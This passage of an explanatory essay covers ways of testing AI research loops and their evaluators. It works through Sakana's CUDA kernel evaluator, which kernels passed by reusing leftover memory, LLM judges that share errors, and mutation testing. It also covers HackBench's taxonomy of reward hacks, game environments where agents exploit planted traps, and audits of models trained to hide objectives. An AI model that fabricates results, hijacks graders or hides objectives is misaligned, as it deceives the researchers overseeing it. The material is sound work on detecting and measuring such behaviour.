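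Metamorphic relations can help separate the differences that matter from those that don't. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, compare two versions of a self-driving system in a simulator. A car can often take several equally safe paths, so a difference between versions may be harmless. Their program therefore searches for traffic scenes, and small alterations to them, where one version breaks a metamorphic relation much more badly than the other. It starts from scenes recorded in earlier driving and penalises scenes that differ greatly from them, because a failure in a realistic scene matters more. It found more distinct, severe differences than simpler searches did. It also produces if-then rules that describe when the versions diverge, which helps to group the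 differences.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Faster kernels ought to be an easy case for differential testing, since their outputs should match those of an existing reference. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The system, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), started with 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a machine learning library. The models translated each task into a kernel, and the evaluator compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's. Once a kernel matched within a tolerance, the models looked for faster variants that still matched. The paper reports kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and speed-ups of more than 50 times on a few operations.

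*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders who examined the results could not verify the speed-ups. One of them, a Twitter user, found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. This let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana's researchers acknowledged the flaw, wrote that it affected a small percentage of cases, and repaired the evaluator.

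A flaw of this kind could arise if an evaluator computes the reference answer first and then frees the answer's memory without clearing it. A kernel that does nothing might receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. Its output would match the reference perfectly, and it would run extremely fast.

Some of the tasks were also poor tests. In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 without the tasks that had loopholes. Some cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as the originals. On some tasks, the correct outputs were so small that numerical error could be larger than the outputs themselves. If every correct value is below 0.00001 and the evaluator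 tolerates errors of that size, a kernel that always returns zero will pass.

The follow-up used a sounder comparison, which tests each kernel from several starting states and with several input settings, and measures speed in more than one way. On input sizes not used in the search, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex block kept it.

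The original comparison should also have kept the reference answer out of the kernel's reach and filled the output memory with meaningless values before each run. Submitting a kernel that does nothing would have quickly tested whether the evaluator rejected anything. A strong baseline matters too. When Lange, Prasad and colleagues sped up the original code with PyTorch's own compiler, the number of tasks on which their kernels were at least as fast fell from 186 to 149. Someone should also time the kernel inside a real training program, as Srikanth and colleagues did.

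### When both systems make the same mistake

Even with a working evaluator, two systems can agree on a wrong answer. Engineers once hoped to make this very rare in critical software by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 programs from one specification to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

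Six programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. The students made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For instance, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers.

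The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose two checks examine a faulty change, and each has a probability *p* of missing the fault. Let *E₁* be 1 if the first check misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *E₂* in the same way for the second. The probability that both miss is the average of *E₁E₂*, which equals the product of their averages, *p²*, plus their covariance. Each variable has variance *p(1 − p)*, so if their correlation is *ρ*, the covariance is *ρp(1 − p)*. Therefore

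*P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)*.

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. When the first check misses a fault, the second then has a 55% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%.

Suppose also that half of proposed changes are faulty and that both checks always pass the good ones. After one check, 9.1% of the accepted changes are faulty. A second check reduces this to 1.0% if it is independent of the first, but only to 5.2% if the correlation between them is 0.5.

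### Language models as judges

When outputs have no answer key, many research loops use a language model as a judge, and some add more models to check the first. How much the extra judges help depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. (This 60% is not the *ρ* in the formula, which measures how much models tend to be wrong on the same questions.) Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

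Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted mistakes that they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. This is a serious problem for a loop meant to improve on the best existing models, since the judge will penalise a new model on the questions that the new model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

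Judges also tend to favour their own outputs, which researchers call self-preference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this extends to other models that resemble the judge. They measure similarity by

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*,

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

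The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but it suggests that using another company's model as the judge is not enough to remove the bias. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, so the problem may grow as models improve.

A larger panel of judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

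If *k* votes have equal variance *v* and average correlation *φ*, their average has variance *v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k*. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v/n*. Setting these equal shows that the panel is worth

*n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

independent votes. For Kohli's nine judges, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

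The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all items, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous items, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

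Attempts to reduce the correlation by rewording the instructions, reordering the labels or adding randomness had little effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different families.

Choosing models whose errors are less correlated may do little to reduce the share of false claims they both accept. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes that read the internal activity of 15 models to test whether each model could tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to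 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept a given false claim. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each judge's error rate reduces the chance to 4.2%. For judges like these, improving accuracy can easily matter more than choosing a judge from a different family.

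Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two judges a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, the judges jointly accept at least 6% of the false claims. If both also accept the false claim and reject the true one on another 4 pairs, the real figure is 10%, but those 4 cases look exactly like correct answers. Checking consistency can't show which claim is true, which is also why the always-wrong model passes the swap test.

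On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false. Without labels, the test could prove only 2% to 11%.

### Where independence comes from

Two judges are likely to share mistakes if they learned from similar data, look at the same evidence and assess it in the same way. For example, when an agent reports that it has fixed a bug, two language models that read the code and the agent's explanation may both accept a plausible but mistaken argument. A program that runs the code on the input that triggered the bug is unaffected by that argument. It can also miss faults, for instance if it tries too few inputs, but these will often be different from the faults the language models miss.

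Patel and Hierons collect similar advice for conventional software. Besides using separate teams, developers can vary the algorithm, the programming language and the platform. For example, a mistake in handling memory addresses is less likely to appear in both versions if one is written in C++ and the other in Java. The table applies this advice to AI research.

| First check | Second check that adds little | Second check that adds more |
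|---|---|---|
| A model reads a code change | Another model reads the same change | Running the changed code on new inputs |
| A kernel's speed when it runs alone | Timing it again in the same way | Its speed inside a real training program |
| Accuracy on a validation set | Another training run, scored on the same set | Accuracy on questions from a different source |
| A judge reads the agent's report | The same judge with reworded instructions | A judge examines the raw logs and repeats the analysis |

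Sakana's follow-up checked proposed kernels in two stages. Language models first read each kernel and predicted whether it would compile, use memory properly and give accurate results. They were right 73% to 82% of the time on small sets of examples, which is far too unreliable for a final verdict. But the kernels they favoured then ran on real hardware, so a wrong approval wasted only some computing time. With this filter, the share of working kernels among those that reached the hardware rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward computations. The hardware test could not correct wrong rejections, because rejected kernels never reached it.

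A fairly poor second check can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first check misses 10% of faults, adding an independent check that misses 40% lowers the joint miss rate to 4%. Adding a check that misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, lowers it to 5.5%. Expert human review can also add different evidence, though people share mistakes too. In Kohli's data, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

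One way to estimate the correlation between the two checks' misses is to plant known faults and count how many both checks miss. A description of the checks isn't enough to determine it, and ordinary use doesn't reveal it because a fault that both checks miss produces no disagreement to investigate.

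## Mutation testing: planting known faults to measure the checks

Since the 1970s, software engineers have planted faults in programs to find out how good their tests are, a method called mutation testing. Unlike metamorphic and differential testing, which check a system, mutation testing checks the tests themselves. Because the tester knows what is wrong with each altered program, they also know what a good set of tests should catch.

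DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, gave the main reason for expecting this to work. The procedure is:

1. Start with a program that passes all its tests.
2. Make many copies, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Each copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on every mutant.
4. Count the mutants that make at least one test fail.
5. Look at the survivors, and add tests that would catch them.

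Suppose a program accepts a change to a model if the new score minus the old score is at least 2 points. Its developer has written two tests, which check that the program accepts a gain of 5 and rejects a loss of 3. One mutant subtracts the scores in the wrong order, and the first test catches it. A second mutant accepts any gain of at least 0, and a third requires more than 2 points. Both survive, which shows the developer that the tests don't cover small gains. Adding a test with a gain of 1 catches the second mutant, and adding one with a gain of exactly 2 catches the third.

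Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If scores always come in whole points, a mutant that requires "more than 1" makes the same decisions as a program that requires "at least 2". No test can distinguish an equivalent mutant of this kind from the original, so testers leave it out of the count. With *M* mutants, of which *E* are equivalent and the tests detect *K*, the mutation score is

*K / (M − E)*.

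No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, and people usually have to look for them by hand.

Real bugs are often much more complicated than a wrong symbol, so using simple planted faults in their place relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers usually write programs that a few small changes would make correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, also require that the programmer understood the task well. The coupling effect is the tendency of tests that detect simple faults to detect complex ones too.

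The first assumption fits AI agents less well. An agent that has learned to raise a score may write code that is far from a correct solution, such as a kernel that does no work and returns an answer left in memory. Swapping one symbol in a good kernel would rarely produce such code. For AI research, testers therefore need to plant whole exploits as well as small mistakes.

### Whether mutants predict real faults

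*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the coupling effect on 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the study compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, that test should also catch some mutants the others missed. It did for 73% of the faults. But when the added test did not run any new part of the program, it caught only about two more mutants on average.

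The other 27% comprised 95 faults. Better ways of generating mutants could have represented 32 of them. Just and colleagues found no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 63, or 17% of all the faults. Most of these came from wrong algorithms, which the developers had to modify or rewrite.

Test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, pointed out that this could simply be because larger sets catch more of both. In Java and C programs, they found that most correlations between the two lay between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only sets of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

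Mutants can still be useful. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of test sets that had the highest mutation scores with random sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top sets improved fault detection by an average of 11% for the Java faults and 46% for the C faults. They gave no significant improvement for 93 of 231 Java faults and 9 of 68 C faults.

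A likely reason for the weak correlation is that few mutants resemble any particular fault. In the same study, fewer than 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad planted mutants only in the lines that developers had changed to fix a bug. Even there, only 9.92% of 32,002 mutants made the same tests fail for the same reasons as the real bug. About half of the 144 bugs had at least one such mutant.

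A mutation score is a good guide to where tests are weak, and a very high score is some evidence that they are strong. But the score isn't an estimate of the share of real faults the tests will catch, so a team whose tests catch 80% of mutants can't assume they will catch 80% of next year's bugs.

### Planting faults in AI research

The same method works for any check on a research loop, including a model that reads code or a person who reviews results. The tester plants a fault in the research and sees whether the check detects it.

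| Where | Planted fault | A check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A pass through the data ends without training on any of it | Counting the examples processed |
| Evaluation code | The scorer reports the best seed instead of the average | Recomputing the average from the raw results |
| Data | Fifty test questions, with answers, are in the training data | Searching for overlaps |
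| Research record | The agent writes a results file for an experiment it never ran | Repeating the experiment |

Real bugs are a good source of training faults. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoBenchmark, in which agents write benchmarks. One of these benchmarks uses silent bugs from the histories of widely used training libraries, such as leaving part of the loss out of the reported total.

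Conventional tests usually either catch a mutant or miss it, but many checks in AI research depend on noisy scores. Suppose the comparison between the old and new versions has a standard error of 2.2 points, as in the earlier example with 200 paired questions, and the evaluator raises an alarm if the score drops by more than 3.6 points. This check will catch a fault that lowers the score by 6 points about 86% of the time, but one that lowers it by 2 points only about 23% of the time. A single detection rate for "training bugs" would hide this difference. It is better to plant the same fault at several strengths, for instance by corrupting 1%, 5% and 20% of the labels, and report a detection rate for each.

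Noise also makes it harder to recognise an equivalent mutant. If corrupting 1% of the labels does not lower the score, the training method may tolerate the errors, or the test may be too small to show the damage. Repeating the comparison many times can help to tell these two cases apart, but the tester can do this set of repeats only once, when preparing the fault.

The planted cases should look like ordinary proposals, because reviewers who know they are taking a test may be unusually careful. Somebody also has to keep a sealed list of these cases so that no planted fault ends up in the real system.

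Planted faults can also show how much two checks' mistakes overlap. Suppose a tester plants 200 faults and each check misses 20, including 11 that both miss. If the checks were independent, they would have only about two misses in common. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, and the formula for shared mistakes gives a correlation of (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5.

### Changes that do nothing and changes that help

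An evaluator that rejects every proposal gets a perfect mutation score, so a tester also needs to include changes that should pass. The tester needs changes that do nothing as well, to measure how often the evaluator accepts useless ones.

A placebo is a change with no real effect. The simplest is the same model retrained with a different random seed and submitted as a new method. If the evaluator includes a judge that reads the agent's report, the placebo should come with a plausible explanation of why it would work, since the judge might accept it because of the explanation. Renaming the variables in a program is a useful placebo for differential tests, which should find no difference beyond rounding error.

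The placebos have to go through the same selection as real proposals. If a loop submits only the best of 150 attempts for approval, the right comparison is the best of 150 placebos. Testing with a single placebo would make the evaluator look much safer than it is.

Measuring a low false-acceptance rate takes many placebos. If none of 20 pass, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If five of 100 pass, it is probably between 2% and 11%.

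A known-good change is one that people have already established as a real improvement, such as the better step size for the AdamW optimizer. A tester could put the old step size back into the baseline and submit the correction as a proposal. An evaluator that rejects the correction is probably missing other improvements too.

A judge model may approve a famous improvement because it appeared in the training data, without using the evidence provided. A tester can avoid this by removing a useful component from the team's own system, confirming over many runs that performance drops, and then proposing to restore the component. The known-good changes can also be too large. If they all add 8 points and most real improvements add 2, the evaluator will detect far fewer real improvements than the test suggests.

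### HackBench

Li and colleagues' HackBench, released in October 2026, tests whether a language model can read the full record of an agent's research and find the commands that amount to reward hacking. Of its 169 records, 41 contain natural hacks and 128 contain planted ones.

The records come from 13 machine learning tasks, including a version of the weak-to-strong problem. Two models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, worked on the tasks through a simple command line. They rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and when they did, they used only a few methods. The researchers therefore sorted possible hacks into eight types and planted more:

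- **Fabrication**: writing fake results, such as a file reporting a perfect score.
- **Grader hijack**: editing the evaluation code, for instance to keep the best seed instead of the average.
- **Label leakage**: using held-out data for training or for choosing a model.
- **Omission**: leaving unfavourable results out of the average.
- **Substitution**: replacing the required data, model or evaluation with an easier one.
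- **Skipping the work**: submitting recycled predictions as a new method.
- **Overfitting**: exploiting known features of the test data, such as equal numbers of each answer.
- **Measurement exploit**: taking advantage of what the score leaves out.

A monitor can recognise some of these as cheating only if it understands the purpose of the task. In one task, an agent has to make a language model answer requests faster, but the score does not depend on the quality of the answers. Returning meaningless text can raise the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

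To plant a hack, GLM-5.2 inserted commands into a genuine record and then altered the later output wherever those commands would have changed it. For example, if a planted command edits a results file, the new number has to appear when the agent later opens that file. Without this step, a monitor could find the hack just by looking for contradictions. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked that each planted hack was really a hack and that the record was consistent. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

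For the natural hacks, GPT-5.6 Sol screened records in eight pieces each, and people audited the candidates.

The typical record is more than a million characters long. The median record has 264 commands, and the median number at fault is one. Some hacks span many more commands, up to 383 in a single record.

Each monitor had to list the commands that made up the hack. Precision is the share of the listed commands that were at fault, and recall is the share of the faulty commands that the monitor listed. They combine into

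*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

If one command is at fault and a monitor lists that command and one other, the monitor's precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%. Li and colleagues computed all three measures for each record and averaged them over the 169 records.

| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
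| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 54.59 | 58.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 57.87 | 55.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

Even the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the faulty commands in the average record. That is poor if the monitor is the only check, but a person who has to review a million characters would still save a lot of time by starting with the commands it flagged. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something in the record is wrong, so these scores may understate how often a monitor would raise a useful alarm.

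In another respect, the test is easier than real monitoring, because every record contains a hack. HackBench therefore does not measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm on honest work. The precision figures count innocent commands only in records where the agent cheated. If cheating is rare, a monitor that flags one honest record in ten will produce mostly false alarms, but it could still score well on HackBench.

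The natural set excludes any hack that GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked during screening. The benchmark may therefore favour that model, and it probably contains too few of the hacks that are hardest for models in general to detect.

### Planting the opportunity to cheat

Instead of planting a hack in a finished record, a tester can plant an opportunity and see whether the agent takes it. This measures the agent's behavior, whereas HackBench measures the monitor's skill. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Each agent could play the game or explore a small file system that contained one or more traps:

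- a hidden file with the solution;
- the game's source code, with a bug that a player could exploit;
- a file revealing the opponent's instructions;
- a file whose contents would be inserted into what the opponent reads.

The program around the game records every action, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behavior to determine whether it used a trap.

Across 12 models and 21 games, agents used a trap in an average of 17.2% of trajectories, each consisting of three games in a row. They exploited the bug in 34.8% of trajectories but tampered with the opponent's input in only 3.8%. Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate on one trap did not predict a low rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug 28% of the time.

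In separate experiments with five models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced cheating but did not stop it. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. This suggests that if a model in a research loop doesn't cheat on a few easy tasks, that is weak evidence that it won't cheat during long runs on hard ones.

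The automatic verdict is only as accurate as its definition of a hack. Opening the hidden file counts as a hack even if the agent was just looking around and did not use the answer, while an exploit that nobody planted does not count.

These environments also produce labelled records of cheating and honest play on the same tasks, which HackBench lacks. A tester could give both kinds to a monitor and measure its false alarms as well as its detections. Records of research would be more useful than records of Wordle, and the same design would work for research.

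### Audits of models with hidden objectives

The fault can also be planted in the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking and to conceal it. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model, and three of them found the objective.

This audit involved only one model and four teams, so it shows that such audits can succeed but gives only a rough idea of how often. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and tests it on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behavior in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with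 two methods of training the model not to admit it.

The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the target model and sometimes had an extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

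Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviors. The easiest models had learned the behavior from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

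A single detection rate can be seriously misleading because it depends on which models the tools are tested on. A team that used only the easiest models would conclude that its tools work well. Nobody knows which kind of test model most resembles one that acquires a bad objective by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberate, narrow training may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually, so even the hardest of these models could be too easy a test.

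In an audit, the counterpart of an equivalent mutant is a model whose training failed to produce the planted behavior, so an auditor who finds nothing has made no mistake. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. The original 70-billion-parameter models had all met a weaker requirement, which was to show their behaviors more strongly than the unaltered model.

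Training a model to show a planted behavior can also damage its general ability, and an auditor might notice the damage instead of the hidden objective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model shows the behavior reliably and remains as capable as the original. Earlier studies, including the one by Marks and colleagues, usually reported the first check but rarely the second.

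All 56 models in AuditBench have something to find, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a hidden objective in an unaltered model. Adding unaltered models as controls would help, but they have quirks of their own, so some of what an auditor reports about them might be true.

### How many accepted changes are real

Detection rates help estimate how far to trust a change that has passed. Suppose a proposer submits 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements. The evaluator accepts an estimated 80% of real improvements, based on tests with known-good changes, and 5% of the rest, based on tests with placebos. On average, it will accept 8 of the 10 real improvements and 4.5 of the other 90, so about 64% of the accepted changes will be real improvements.

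In general, if a share *π* of proposals are real improvements, the evaluator accepts a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, then the share of accepted changes that are real is

*πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)*.

A test with a 5% error rate can be right much less than 95% of the time, because its accuracy depends heavily on how good the proposals are. In the table, the evaluator stays the same and only the share of real improvements among 100 proposals changes.

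| Real improvements proposed | Real changes accepted | False changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 25 | 20 | 3.75 | 84% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

These base rates are realistic. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. At those rates, 40% to 91% of the rewrites this evaluator accepts would be real improvements. The base rate tends to fall during a search as the easy improvements run out, so a late acceptance deserves less trust than an early one.

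When good proposals are rare, reducing false acceptances helps more than detecting more of the real improvements. If 10 of 100 proposals are real improvements, detecting all 10 would raise the share of accepted changes that are real from 64% to 69%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 78%.

Nobody can observe *π* directly, but a loop can estimate it from how often the evaluator accepts a proposal. If that share is *a*, then

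*π = (a − f) / (s − f)*.

In the example, the evaluator accepts 12.5% of proposals, so the estimated share of real improvements is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or 10%. If it accepted only 5%, the rate at which it accepts placebos, there would be no evidence that any of the proposals were real improvements. With 100 proposals, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of more than 4 points even if *s* and *f* are known exactly, so a precise estimate requires many more proposals.

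The rates are also uncertain. If the 5% comes from accepting five of 100 placebos, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and the share of accepted changes that are real could range from about 82% down to 45%.

A single false acceptance rate also treats all bad proposals alike. If 5 of the 90 bad proposals are exploits that the evaluator accepts 80% of the time, and the other 85 do nothing, the evaluator accepts 4 exploits and about 4.25 useless changes. The share of accepted changes that are real then falls from 64% to 49%. Placebos contain no exploits, so they would never reveal this drop, but planted exploits would if they resemble the ones the proposer actually finds.

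### Faults that nobody thought of

That condition is the main weakness of the method. People can plant only the faults they think of, and they have probably already designed their checks to catch those. The researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment had not foreseen the agents' tricks, so a set of planted exploits written beforehand would have contained none of them, and a perfect score on it would have been misleading.

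The objection applies mostly to high scores. If a monitor misses a quarter of the faulty commands that people thought of, that is a good reason to improve it, whatever else it might miss. But when a check catches nearly every planted fault, how much that shows depends on where the faults came from.

Naturally occurring faults are one answer, since nobody had to imagine them. However, they are scarce, as HackBench's 41 records show, and they include only faults that somebody has noticed. It is still worth comparing the detection rates for natural and planted faults, because a much lower rate for the natural ones would mean that the planted ones are too easy. HackBench's overall scores don't allow this comparison because they average the two kinds.

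Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that this seemed true of faults planted by hand, while automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults. An expert who sets out to fool a check may choose unusually subtle faults, and the resulting detection rate would then underestimate how often the check catches ordinary mistakes.

Another answer is to have separate teams design the faults without knowing how the checks work. Comparing two teams' lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team thinks of 20 ways to exploit an evaluator, the other thinks of 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's exploits. If it also found half of all exploits, there are about 50, of which the teams have listed 35 and missed 15. The true number missed is probably higher, because people with similar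 training tend to think of the same exploits, which makes the lists overlap more. Automated searches can add exploits that neither team would have considered.

Teams also need to renew the set of faults regularly. HackBench is public, so future models may train on it and developers may tune their monitors to it. Scores would then rise even if the monitors were no better at finding other faults. A team can keep some faults private, retire those it has used often, and add variants of each exploit that turns up in real work. It should report results for old and new faults separately. If a monitor catches 90% of last year's faults but only 60% of those added this month, the 60% is the better guide to how it will do on future faults.

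## What happens when the proposer optimizes against the tests

Ordinary programming mistakes, such as typing a minus sign instead of a plus, do not tend to fall where the tests are weak, so the detection rate for some of them is a rough guide to the rate for the rest. But a research loop keeps the proposals with the best scores, so it will tend to keep an exploit that raises the score if the evaluator misses it.

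Suppose one proposal in 1,000 contains an exploit that the evaluator does not detect. The chance that 1,000 independent proposals include at least one such exploit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 5,000 proposals it is over 99%. An exploit can often raise the score more than a real improvement can, so the highest-scoring proposal may well contain one.

An exploit can spread even if the proposer doesn't intend to cheat. Suppose each new proposal builds on an earlier one and inherits any exploit in it, and the loop is three times as likely to build on a given proposal if it contains the exploit. The odds that a proposal contains the exploit then triple every round. If 0.1% of proposals contain it at the start, 2.6% do after three rounds, 42% after six and 69% after seven. Reinforcement learning can spread habits in a model similarly, since it makes rewarded behavior more common. Apollo Research's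 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways this can happen:

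- **Regressional.** Scores contain luck, so the top scorers were partly lucky. This is the winner's curse, and a fresh test removes it.
- **Extremal.** The score and the property go together among ordinary systems but come apart among unusual ones. A model's error after 25 minutes of training may predict its final error for most recipes, but not for one that speeds up early progress at the expense of later progress.
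- **Causal.** Something else produces both the score and the property, and a change raises the score without affecting that cause. Careful answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers does not make it careful.
- **Adversarial.** Another party with its own aims acts on the score, as when an agent looks for holes in its grader.

Only the last kind requires an opponent. Adding test items reduces the first kind but does little about the other three, because a change that exploits the tests can score as well on a million items as on a hundred.

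### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never lead a system astray. Let a policy *π* be a rule for acting, and let *J(π)* be the average reward it earns. A proxy is unhackable if the set of available policies contains no pair *π* and *π′* with

*J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)* and *J_true(π′) < J_true(π)*.

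"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that if a system can follow any policy, including random mixtures, some change in policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it brings about each outcome. Suppose the true value is accuracy plus honesty, and the proxy is accuracy alone. A change that adds 1 to accuracy and subtracts 2 from honesty raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true value by 1. Unless the two sets of weights are proportional, the full set of policies will include some trade of this kind.

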